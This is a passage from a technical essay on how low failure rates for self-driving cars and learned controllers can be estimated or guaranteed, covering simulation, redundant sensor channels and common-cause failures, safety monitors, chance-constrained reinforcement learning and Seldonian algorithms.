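Suppose a fleet records 100 near misses in a million miles, each with a margin under one second, and σ is 0.15 seconds. It should have one crash every 7.9 million miles if ξ is zero, every 1.7 million if ξ is 0.1, and every 590 million if ξ is −0.1. A hundred near misses determine ξ only to within about 0.1 either way, so the data are consistent with all three rates.

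More data would narrow the range but wouldn't help if crashes have different causes from near misses. A car that brakes late has many close calls for every crash, but one that fails to see a pedestrian may have none before it hits someone. The trend can also change within one kind of danger. In the OpenPilot simulations, the frequency of events fell steeply at around one second to collision, so extrapolating from milder events would probably have predicted too many crashes.

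### A rate in the simulator is not a rate on the road

Every method that uses simulation measures the failure rate in the simulator. If a rare situation is more or less common there than on the road, the estimate will be wrong. For example, if pedestrians step out in one scene out of 10,000 in the simulator but one out of 2,000 on the road, the car in the earlier example will have five pedestrian crashes per million scenes instead of the estimated one. Running more simulations only narrows the error range around the wrong number. Norden and colleagues write that "no search algorithm can inherently correct for a poor simulation environment".

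The experiments above could easily have contained such errors. The recordings O'Kelly and colleagues used show how people drive around each other but not how they react to an automated car. Norden and colleagues did not simulate radar, so in a real car OpenPilot might have avoided some of the crashes. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather.

Simulation can still reduce the amount of road data needed to measure dangers that engineers already know about, provided that the simulated car reacts as the real one would. A developer needs 100 million real scenes to measure the pedestrian crash rate directly to within 10%, but only a million to measure how often pedestrians step out. The simulator can then estimate the chance of a crash when they do. If each part has an error of 10%, the combined error is 14%.

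Developers can also check a simulator's predictions against road data. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide to the EU's rules for automated vehicles, includes an appendix on assessing whether virtual tests are credible. But a check can only be as precise as the road data. Waymo's robotaxis had nearly 200 injury crashes in their first 271 million miles, enough to test a simulator's prediction of that rate to within about 7%. They had only two fatal crashes, so a test of the predicted fatal crash rate would have an error of about 70%. A simulator that predicts injury crashes well deserves some trust on fatal ones, but the two kinds of crash may have different causes.

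Another approach is to account for the gap between simulation and reality in the bound itself. Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensor errors by simulating the largest errors that a safety specification would allow. A sensor that meets the specification should then be at least as safe as the simulated one. Sinha and colleagues suggest finding the highest failure rate across a range of plausible traffic models.

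A simple version of such a bound assumes that no modelled situation is more than R times as common on the road as in the simulator. Suppose also that a fleet has driven n hours without meeting any situation that the simulator leaves out. With 95% confidence in the road evidence, and ignoring any error in the simulated rate,

road failure rate ≤ R × simulated rate + 3/n

If R is 3, the simulated rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour and n is 10 million hours, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁹ + 3 × 10⁻⁷. The second term is 100 times larger than the first, so the bound is about the same as the one from 10 million hours of driving without a failure. The advantage is that the road evidence is about the world and not the software, so a developer who updates the controller can keep it and rerun the simulations, whereas a failure-free driving record would have to start again.

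Lowering the whole bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour would still take more than 3 billion hours on the road, unless the developer could show that the car usually copes with situations nobody thought to simulate. The smallest rate in the experiments above is much higher: Feng and colleagues measured 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per test, which is one crash every 1.6 million miles, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at an assumed 60 mph. They confirmed this rate with 234 million plain runs in the same simulator, not with crashes on public roads.

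## Can a very low rate be built up from redundant parts?

Neither driving nor simulation can directly support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but multiplication seems to offer a way round the problem. Suppose a car has two separate systems for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same pedestrian is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

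Testing the pair as one system would take 300 million failure-free trials at 95% confidence. Testing each detector on its own takes about 30,000.

Engineers call these parallel systems channels. Some designs use three channels and a majority vote, so that one faulty channel can't slam on the brakes by itself. The vote fails when at least two channels fail. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small.

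### Mobileye's route to 10⁻⁹

The best-known attempt to use this arithmetic for cars is Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). It puts the death rate from human driving at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumes that society would want machines to be 1,000 times safer. Its figure for human driving is about three times the US rate calculated earlier, so the target is closer to a 300-fold improvement on American drivers.

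They estimated that checking this target directly would take a billion hours of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three billion hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore treat planning and sensing separately. For planning they rely on proof, using a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One rule sets the gap to the car in front. If both cars are travelling at speed v, a simplified version is

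gap = vρ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where ρ is the response time, b is how hard the following car will brake, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. At 30 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 s, b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 49 metres. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the follower needs 60 metres and hits it. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to braking that hard.

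RSS classifies such events as unreasonable and lets the car plan as if they won't happen. It also doesn't guarantee that nobody will hit the car. The 10⁻⁹ target for sensing errors therefore covers only crashes that the automated car causes, whereas the human rate includes every death.

For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three subsystems based on different technologies. Each can make two kinds of dangerous mistake: missing a real danger, or reporting a "ghost" that makes the car brake hard for nothing. They don't assume perfect independence. They assume only that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as independence would predict. Adding up three pairs and two kinds of mistake gives

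chance of a dangerous sensing mistake ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows each subsystem a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for each kind of mistake. Demonstrating that rate takes about 230,000 failure-free hours, the same order of magnitude as their estimate of 10⁵. Engineers can also replay the same recordings after a software update instead of collecting the data again.

### What 1% of shared failures does

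All of this depends on c staying small. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If a share β of each channel's failures also hits the other channel, the chance that both fail is

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term contains p only once, so it quickly dominates. With p at 10⁻⁴:

| Share of failures that hit both channels | Chance that both fail |
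|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A common-cause share of 1% makes the pair 100 times worse than simple multiplication would give. With the same share, c in Mobileye's formula would be nearly 800. Each subsystem would then need a rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ to get the pair back to 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that subsystem rate would take 180 million hours.

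This can happen even if the channels share no parts. Suppose 1% of scenes are difficult, and each detector fails in 1% of those and never elsewhere. Each then has an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁴. Even if their failures are independent within the difficult scenes, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶, rather than the 10⁻⁸ given by multiplying their overall rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that, in general, the joint failure probability is the product of the two rates plus a term that is usually unknown, the covariance of the channels' "difficulty functions", which describe how likely each channel is to fail in each situation.

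Mobileye answers that different sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while a camera handles metal objects better but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the camera tends to miss objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there. This is a good argument about weather, but sensors can also fail together for other reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines its sensor readings, and to bad conditions that coincide with worn or misaligned sensors.

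### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The classic test of independence used conventional software. For Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, the programs ran on the same million random inputs.

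The programs did well individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than the overall figures suggest. One program failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on 94 of them. Independence predicts 0.2 shared failures for that pair, so its c is about 420.

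About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, several programmers forgot the case where the angle is 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If the second explanation is right, the common-cause share will rise as the channels improve.

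Supporters of multi-version software attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. The original paper tested one small program and didn't conclude that redundancy is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Various models wrote 48 acceptable programs in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with a prediction of 115. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one, an improvement of around a thousandfold.

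### Why a test cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli show that the problem remains even if testing reveals no shared failures. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, the system would fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. But suppose the programs actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no shared failures, and a developer who then assumed independence would claim a rate more than 300 times too low.

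To show that redundant parts rarely fail together, the developer would have to measure the rate of shared failures, which takes as long as testing the complete system. Experiments on less reliable programs can refute the assumption that failures are independent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish it for programs that hardly ever fail.

### Networks trained on similar data

Training data can be a common cause of failure in neural networks. Two pedestrian detectors trained on footage in which no one crawls across a road may both miss a person who does, even if different companies built them.

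Most of the recent measurements come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of results and 42% on another, where random guessing would have given 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. That fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that shared mistakes are the last to be eliminated. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) also found substantial correlations, particularly between models that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks).

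In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003% of questions, even with each model wrong half the time.

These results make independence a poor default assumption, so a developer who claims a c near 1 should have to justify it. They don't give a value of β for a car, because the models fail far more often than a driving system could be allowed to, and because the models all read the same text, whereas a camera and a radar receive different signals.

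Developers can at least measure the overlap at ordinary error rates. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) calculate the share of objects that at least one detector gets right and the share that all of them get right. If two detectors view a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog, and both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, the shares are two thirds and one third. The reliability of any voting rule lies between these two shares. It can't exceed the higher one because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed.

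### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Another option is to pair the learned controller with a simple safety monitor, as Zhao and colleagues hope to do. If the car is about to break a safety rule, the monitor hands control to a fallback such as braking to a stop. The Sizewell B reactor has a similar arrangement. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired backup can also shut the reactor down.

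Littlewood and Rushby show why this pairing is easier to analyse than two fallible channels. They ask how likely the monitor is to be imperfect, meaning that it has any dangerous fault. That is a fixed property of its design, so a difficult scene can't make it more likely. Multiplication is therefore legitimate, even under the harsh assumption that an imperfect monitor fails whenever the controller does:

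system failure rate ≤ M + F × P

F is the controller's failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in anything the controller and monitor share. If F is 10⁻⁶ per hour and P is one in 1,000, then F × P is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

That product is an average over what assessors believe, so a fleet's actual failure rate may never match it. Because every car has the same monitor, there is a 99.9% chance that the monitor works in all of them and a 0.1% chance that the whole fleet fails at up to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

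Showing that P is small requires proof that the monitor intervenes while the fallback can still avoid a crash, whatever the learned controller does before the next check. It also requires proof that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over, and that the code carries out both correctly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) covers part of this for RSS. It used a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS rules don't collide, and then generated code that preserves the proof. The proof covers only motion along the road, not sideways movement.

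The fallback also has to act in time. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010), suggest giving the simple channel only the essential tasks, on a fixed timetable, so that engineers can calculate its longest possible running time. But if the specification allows too much time, the vehicle can crash even when both channels meet their deadlines.

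A monitor can also cause harm by intervening when it shouldn't. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data and triggered a reset. But the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The reset blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented this. Stopping a car isn't always safe either, as when Apollo Go cars stopped simultaneously on Wuhan's motorways.

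The largest gap is in sensing. Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to keep M small, which is plausible for an aircraft fuel system, where the monitor can check the levels in the tanks. A car's monitor has to locate pedestrians, and may rely on the same neural network as the controller to do so. If that network misses a pedestrian with fatal results once in ten million hours, M is 10⁻⁷ and the system can't reach 10⁻⁹, however good the monitor is. The developer could give the monitor its own radar and simpler detection software. A fatal miss would then require both detectors to miss the same pedestrian, but the developer would again need to know how often that happens.

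## How does a target rate become a training objective?

Tests, simulations and backup systems all deal with a controller that already exists. A developer can also build the target rate into training, so that the learning algorithm looks for the best policy among those that are safe enough. Reinforcement learning normally maximises the average return, which is the total reward collected in an episode. With a target rate, the problem becomes

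maximise average return, subject to P(catastrophe in an episode) ≤ p*

The second part is a chance constraint, a kind of requirement that space missions already use. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014).

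### Caution about average return is not enough

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 100 per episode and has a catastrophe once in 1,000 episodes, while policy B earns 95 and has a catastrophe once in a million episodes. If an episode with a catastrophe earns nothing, A's average return is 99.9 and B's is 95.0, so ordinary training favors A.

Some algorithms rank policies by a deliberately low estimate of average return, such as the bottom of a confidence interval, so that a lucky run doesn't mislead them. An accurate estimate of this kind still favours A, the more dangerous policy, because A's average return really is higher. After 10,000 episodes, the 95% lower limit on A's average is about 99.85, and more data brings it closer to 99.9.

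The designer could instead subtract a price C for every catastrophe. B then wins if

95.0 − 0.000001C > 99.9 − 0.001C

which requires C to be above about 4,900. But that price is right only for this pair. If a third policy earns 100 and fails once in 100,000 episodes, B beats it only if C is above about 555,000. To pick a price that delivers one failure in a million, the designer would have to know beforehand how much return each extra bit of safety costs.

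In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 40 cm. A fixed penalty of the right size worked about as well as their constrained method, but that size depended heavily on the task, and they could not know it in advance.

### A limit on average cost is a different limit

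Most safe reinforcement learning methods limit the average cost per episode, as Safety Gym does with its limit of 25 units. A policy can meet such a limit and violate a chance constraint, or violate the limit and meet the constraint. Suppose each unsafe time step costs one unit, the cost limit is 0.05 units per episode, and p* is 1%.

| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Unsafe steps in each | Average cost | Cost limit of 0.05 | Chance limit of 1% |
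|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and brief | 4% | 1 | 0.04 | Passes | Fails |
| Rare and long | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | Fails | Passes |

With a looser cost limit, a policy could break the safety rule in every episode, as Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*.

The disagreement disappears if the cost is 1 for the first catastrophe and 0 afterwards, because the average cost is then the probability of a catastrophe. This describes a fatal crash quite well. But many algorithms also discount the future, typically by multiplying each cost by 0.99 for every step before it. A crash on the 500th step then counts less than 1% as much as a crash on the first, so the average cost no longer equals the probability.

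### Letting the algorithm find the price

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is to put a price on failure and adjust it during training. The algorithm maximises

average return − λ × (P(catastrophe) − p*)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price. It goes up when the policy fails too often and down when the policy is safer than necessary. The algorithm can estimate P(catastrophe) by scoring each episode 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, since the average of those scores is the failure rate.

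Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a room with five obstacles, with p* set at 5%. Each failed episode raised the penalty λ by 0.0019 and each safe one lowered it by 0.0001, so λ stayed level when one episode in 20 failed. It started at zero and settled at about 10 or 20, depending on the version of the algorithm. Reaching 10 takes more than 5,000 failures, which is acceptable in simulation.

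Ono and colleagues used the same idea to choose a landing site on Mars from real terrain data. They minimised the distance the rover would have to drive to its scientific targets, so their λ converts failure probability into metres of driving. They knew the equations of motion and the size of the random disturbances, so they could calculate the failure probability.

| Failure probability allowed | Price of a failed landing | Failure probability of the chosen plan | Expected drive |
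|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725 m | 0.990% | 637.8 m |
| 0.1% | 801 m | 0.016% | 644.8 m |
| 0.01% | 911 m | 0.0094% | 645.5 m |

Making the landing about 100 times safer added less than eight metres to the drive. The middle row also shows a weakness of using penalties. At a penalty of around 800 metres, the best target jumps to a part of the map with fewer rocks, and the failure probability drops abruptly. No penalty gives a failure probability of exactly 0.1%, so the algorithm chose a plan about six times safer than required.

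Some methods stop improving safety once the policy meets the target. In *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020), the weight on safety falls to zero at that point, so the trained policy will probably end up close to the target. That makes sense if p* is the true tolerable rate, but it leaves no margin for errors in the estimate.

### Dividing the allowance between time steps

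Standard algorithms handle costs that add up over time, but "no catastrophe at any point in the episode" is not a sum. The union bound turns it into one. Since adding up chances never understates the overall risk, it is enough to require

P(unsafe at step 1) + P(unsafe at step 2) + … + P(unsafe at step T) ≤ p*

The designer can give every step an equal share of the allowed risk, p*/T, or limit only the total and let the algorithm take more risk on the steps where it is most useful. Ono and colleagues limit only the total. Paternain and colleagues put the same condition in terms of averages, and Chen and colleagues restate their result. If the average fraction of unsafe steps is at most p*/T, the probability of an unsafe episode is at most p*.

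The sum counts every unsafe step, so it is too strict when violations last more than one step. Suppose p* is 5% and a typical violation lasts 20 steps. The average number of unsafe steps per episode must stay below 0.05, so only one episode in 400 can contain a violation, instead of one in 20. If an unsafe step ends the episode, the union bound is exact.

Ono and colleagues found only a small loss in a path-planning task with 50 time steps. With limits of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the sums were 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09%, and the failure rates in 10,000 simulations were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%.

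### Stricter stand-ins

Another approach is to replace the chance constraint with a stricter but easier condition. The best known is a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst episodes. Suppose the cost of an episode is the speed of any collision, and the average over the worst 1% of episodes must be at most 10 km/h. Then at most 1% of episodes can have a collision above 10 km/h, because otherwise every episode in the worst 1% would be above 10 km/h, and so would their average.

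CVaR also accounts for how bad the failures are. A policy that crashes in 0.5% of episodes, always at 30 km/h, averages 15 km/h over its worst 1% of episodes, so it fails the CVaR limit although it satisfies the chance constraint. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate, because the average over the worst 1% of episodes is then 100 times that rate, up to a maximum of 1. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) derives training methods for both CVaR limits and chance constraints.

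A cruder stand-in for the chance constraint limits the average cost. By Markov's inequality, a cost that is never negative exceeds d with probability at most (average cost)/d, so keeping the average cost below p* × d satisfies the chance constraint. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) tested this stand-in on a simulated battery in a small power grid, where the total overload could exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. The best policy under the stand-in earned only 0.2% less than the best under the true constraint, but finding it took far more data. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the paper's method for the true constraint found the best policy in all 60 trials, while the stand-in produced no acceptable policy even with 10,000.

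Engineers can also tighten the physical limits. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for a tank of cyanobacteria that produce a blue pigment. The controller set the light and the inflow of nitrate, and had to keep two chemical measurements below their limits throughout a run. The researchers added a safety margin to each limit, trained the controller against the tightened limits, measured its failure rate in 1,000 simulated runs, adjusted the margins and trained again. They allowed a failure rate of 1%, at 99% confidence. Nearly half of the runs broke a limit without the margins and none did with them, while the final concentration of pigment was only 2.4% lower.

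### Following the slope of the failure probability

An algorithm can also reduce the failure probability directly if it can calculate the gradient, meaning how the probability changes with each parameter θ of the policy. For a policy that chooses its actions at random, with probabilities set by a neural network,

gradient of P(catastrophe) = average of F × S

F is 1 if the episode ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. S is the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the episode, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Moving θ in the direction of S would make the episode's actions more likely. Training moves θ the opposite way, so that the actions that led to catastrophe become less likely.

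Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, believed they were the first to give an explicit formula of this kind for staying safe throughout an episode. The following year they improved it with a safety critic, a learned estimate of the chance of staying safe for the rest of the episode. With the critic, an algorithm can evaluate an action by how it changes that chance, instead of waiting for the episode's outcome.

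The comparison of the methods used a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 at all times. Ten policies were trained with each method, and each policy was tested 200 times.

| Method | Target failure rate | Failure rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | None | 15.7% |
| Limit on average cost | 5% | 11.0% |
| Direct gradient | 5% | 6.7% |
| Direct gradient with safety critic | 5% | 4.7% |

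Only the last method met the target on average. On a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car had to reach goals, the version with the critic had a safety score of 99.1% and earned nearly twice the return of a method that limited average cost, which had a safety score of 89.4%.

Mestres and colleagues combine a gradient of the constraint with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. PPO computes a change to the policy, and if that change would break the constraint, judging by the estimated gradient, their method replaces it with the nearest change that wouldn't. They used targets of 10% for the humanoid and 5% for a small drone, and both controllers worked on real hardware without further training. In simulation, the humanoid broke its limits far less often than with PPO alone, but they publish the violation rates only as training curves.

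None of these "failures" is a catastrophe. The drone failed if it came within 10 cm of an obstacle, and the walking humanoid failed if it leaned too far. The target failure rates were also high, and the lowest that any of these researchers checked by simulation was 0.1%, in the path-planning task.

### Training runs out of failures

For a car that drives in 100-second episodes, a target of 10⁻⁶ per episode allows one catastrophe in about 28,000 hours of driving. That rate is 360 times the EU's indicative criterion for deaths, but it is too low for any method that learns from observed failures.

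A learning algorithm usually runs a batch of episodes, estimates the gradients, adjusts the policy and repeats. If the policy fails once in a million episodes, the chance that a batch of 10,000 contains any failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of batches, F is always zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero and provides no information about how to make the policy safer. When a batch does contain a failure, the estimated failure rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but getting within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100 million episodes for a single adjustment. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid for roughly a million episodes in total.

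This problem is harder to see in the formula that Chen and colleagues use, because it multiplies S by 1 for safe episodes instead of failed ones. Nearly every episode then changes the policy. But S averages to zero over all episodes, so the changes from safe episodes almost cancel out, leaving the same tiny effect of the missing failures with much more noise.

The multiplier λ doesn't work well at this rate either. With the step size from the robot experiment and p* at 10⁻⁶, each safe episode would lower λ by two billionths. A multiplier of 10 would take five billion safe episodes to fall to zero, so its value would mostly reflect the failures of much earlier policies.

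Choosing a good penalty for catastrophes wouldn't solve the problem. In the example with three policies, policy B scored highest only if the penalty was more than 555,000. At that penalty, one failure in a batch of 10,000 episodes lowers the average return by about 55, more than half of the policy's usual return, while a batch with no failures doesn't lower it at all. For a policy that fails once in a million episodes, the correct reduction is about 0.6.

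### Do the remedies work?

Near misses are the easiest source of extra training signal. Mestres and colleagues first tried the plain version of the chance constraint, which scores each episode as safe or unsafe, and found that it tended to stall learning even at targets of 5% and 10%. They think the cause may be that the score changes so rarely. Their replacement penalizes each unsafe step by nearly one unit and gives each safe step a small credit that shrinks as the robot gets closer to the limit. The total credit over an episode can't exceed p*. At a target of 10⁻⁶ the credit is tiny, but so is the average penalty from failures, and a batch can measure the credit because it is present in every episode.

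Like extrapolating from near misses, this works only for dangers that build up gradually, such as drifting towards an obstacle. The designer also has to define closeness to danger, and a robot can learn to avoid only the dangers that the definition covers.

Rare-event sampling helps more when engineers know which situations are dangerous. In the earlier example of a car that hits one in 100 pedestrians who step out, putting a pedestrian in half of the scenes gives about 50 crashes in a batch of 10,000, each with a small weight, which is plenty to estimate a gradient. But training changes where the policy is likely to fail, so the sampling distribution has to change too. Neglecting a kind of scene may also be worse in training than in testing, since the algorithm can give up safety in those scenes for higher return without being penalized.

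A safety critic can learn from situations in which failure is common and apply what it learns to episodes that end safely. If one episode in 10,000 reaches a state with a 1% chance of a crash, the critic needs only a few thousand visits to such states to estimate the 1% reasonably well, and the algorithm can then discourage actions that lead there. Precision is harder to achieve, because an error of 0.0001 in the critic's estimate for ordinary driving is 100 times larger than a target of 10⁻⁶. The critic in the robot experiment was unusually easy to learn because Chen and colleagues gave it the distance to the nearest obstacle and left only two numbers to fit. A critic for city traffic would have to learn to recognize danger from camera images.

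I think combining all three could plausibly bring a simulated controller's catastrophe rate well below the rates in these experiments, at least for dangers its designers anticipated. None of the experiments comes close to testing that at 10⁻⁶.

### Why meeting the constraint in training proves little

Choosing between policies by their test results makes the chosen policy look safer than it is. Suppose a developer runs 100 policies for 10,000 episodes each, and every policy fails on average once in 10,000 episodes. About 37 of them will have no failures in the test. If the developer picks one of those, its failure rate is still 100 times higher than a target of 10⁻⁶.

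Petsagkourakis and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their 99% confidence applies to one policy tested once, but their search tried five sets of margins and then up to 13 more. If 18 policies all just missed the target and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 17%. Their final policy had no failures in 1,000 runs, which is better than the target required, so their conclusion probably holds.

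The mathematical guarantees are often weaker than they sound. Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm meets the target on average over the policies it produces during training. A run that alternated between policies with failure rates of 0% and 10% would meet a 5% target on average, but could end on the 10% policy. Mestres and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability that accounts for discounting. With their discount factor of 0.99, a target of 10% and 500 decisions per episode, the bound is about 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the experiments don't meet some of the assumptions.

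When the dynamics are known, calculation can give a tighter bound on the failure rate than simulation. In the path-planning task of Ono and colleagues, six failures in 10,000 simulations support only an upper bound of about 0.12% at 95% confidence, above the 0.1% limit. The calculated bound of 0.09% shows that the plan meets the limit, provided that the model of the disturbances is right, but a learned controller for city traffic has no such model.

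For that controller, the developer has to freeze the finished policy and test it on episodes not used for training or selection. Lu and Yi do this with fresh runs, and their algorithm returns "unresolved" if the policy doesn't pass. At a target of 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, such a test requires about three million episodes without a failure, however the developer trained the policy.

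## How can a learning algorithm refuse to return an unsafe policy?

A Seldonian learning algorithm tests its candidate policy on fresh episodes and returns the policy only if it passes. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". When the test is a separate step after learning, a developer can ignore a bad result. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) named the approach after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

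The user supplies two things. One is a function g that measures undesirable behaviour and is above zero when a solution behaves unacceptably. The other is the confidence error α. If a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns from data D, the algorithm's designer has to ensure that

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

The probability comes from randomness in the data. A particular policy is either acceptable or not, but a different dataset would have led to a different policy. If a thousand developers each collected their own data and ran the algorithm with α at 0.05, at most about 50 should get an unacceptable policy.

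Most methods for chance constraints require the probability of each situation as an input. A Seldonian algorithm estimates this from data, so the user only has to recognise a bad outcome, for example by scoring each crash as 1 and everything else as 0.

### Choose a candidate, then test it

The basic version of the algorithm splits the data into two sets, one with 20% and the other with 80%. It uses the smaller set to choose a single candidate, the one with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. Candidates chosen because they look good on a small set tend to look worse on new data, so one version doubles the margin of error when predicting whether a candidate will pass.

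The algorithm then uses the larger set to calculate an upper bound on g for that candidate, at confidence 1 − α. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less.

The algorithm must not use the larger set to choose the candidate. If it tested two policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, its chance of an error could double to 2α. When there are only a few candidates, it can test all of them on the same data by giving each test an equal share of α.

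### What the wrong bound costs

The safety test needs a formula for the upper bound, and the simplest one in the 2019 paper is Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent measurements that lie within a range of width b, it gives

upper bound = average + b × √(ln(1/α)/(2m))

Suppose each measurement is 1 for an episode with a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so b is 1, and the target rate is 10⁻⁴ per episode. If the test has no failures, the average is zero, and the candidate passes when

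√(ln 20/(2m)) ≤ 10⁻⁴, or m ≥ ln 20/(2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 150 million

The exact binomial bound, used earlier for failure-free demonstrations, requires only about 30,000 episodes. With a 20/80 split, the developer would need about 37,500 in total.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it has to hold for any measurement between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Catastrophe measurements vary far less than that, because nearly all of them are 0. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance observed in the data, so it avoids most of the unnecessary samples.

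| Target rate per episode | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15,000 | 860 | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.5 million | 8,600 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 150 million | 86,000 | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 trillion | 8.6 million | 3.0 million |

These figures are the numbers of failure-free episodes needed at 95% confidence. Each time the target rate falls by a factor of ten, the exact test needs ten times as many episodes and the Hoeffding test needs a hundred times as many.

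Thomas and colleagues often replace Hoeffding's inequality with Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. They call the resulting algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" because the guarantee holds only approximately. On made-up data about job applicants, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000.

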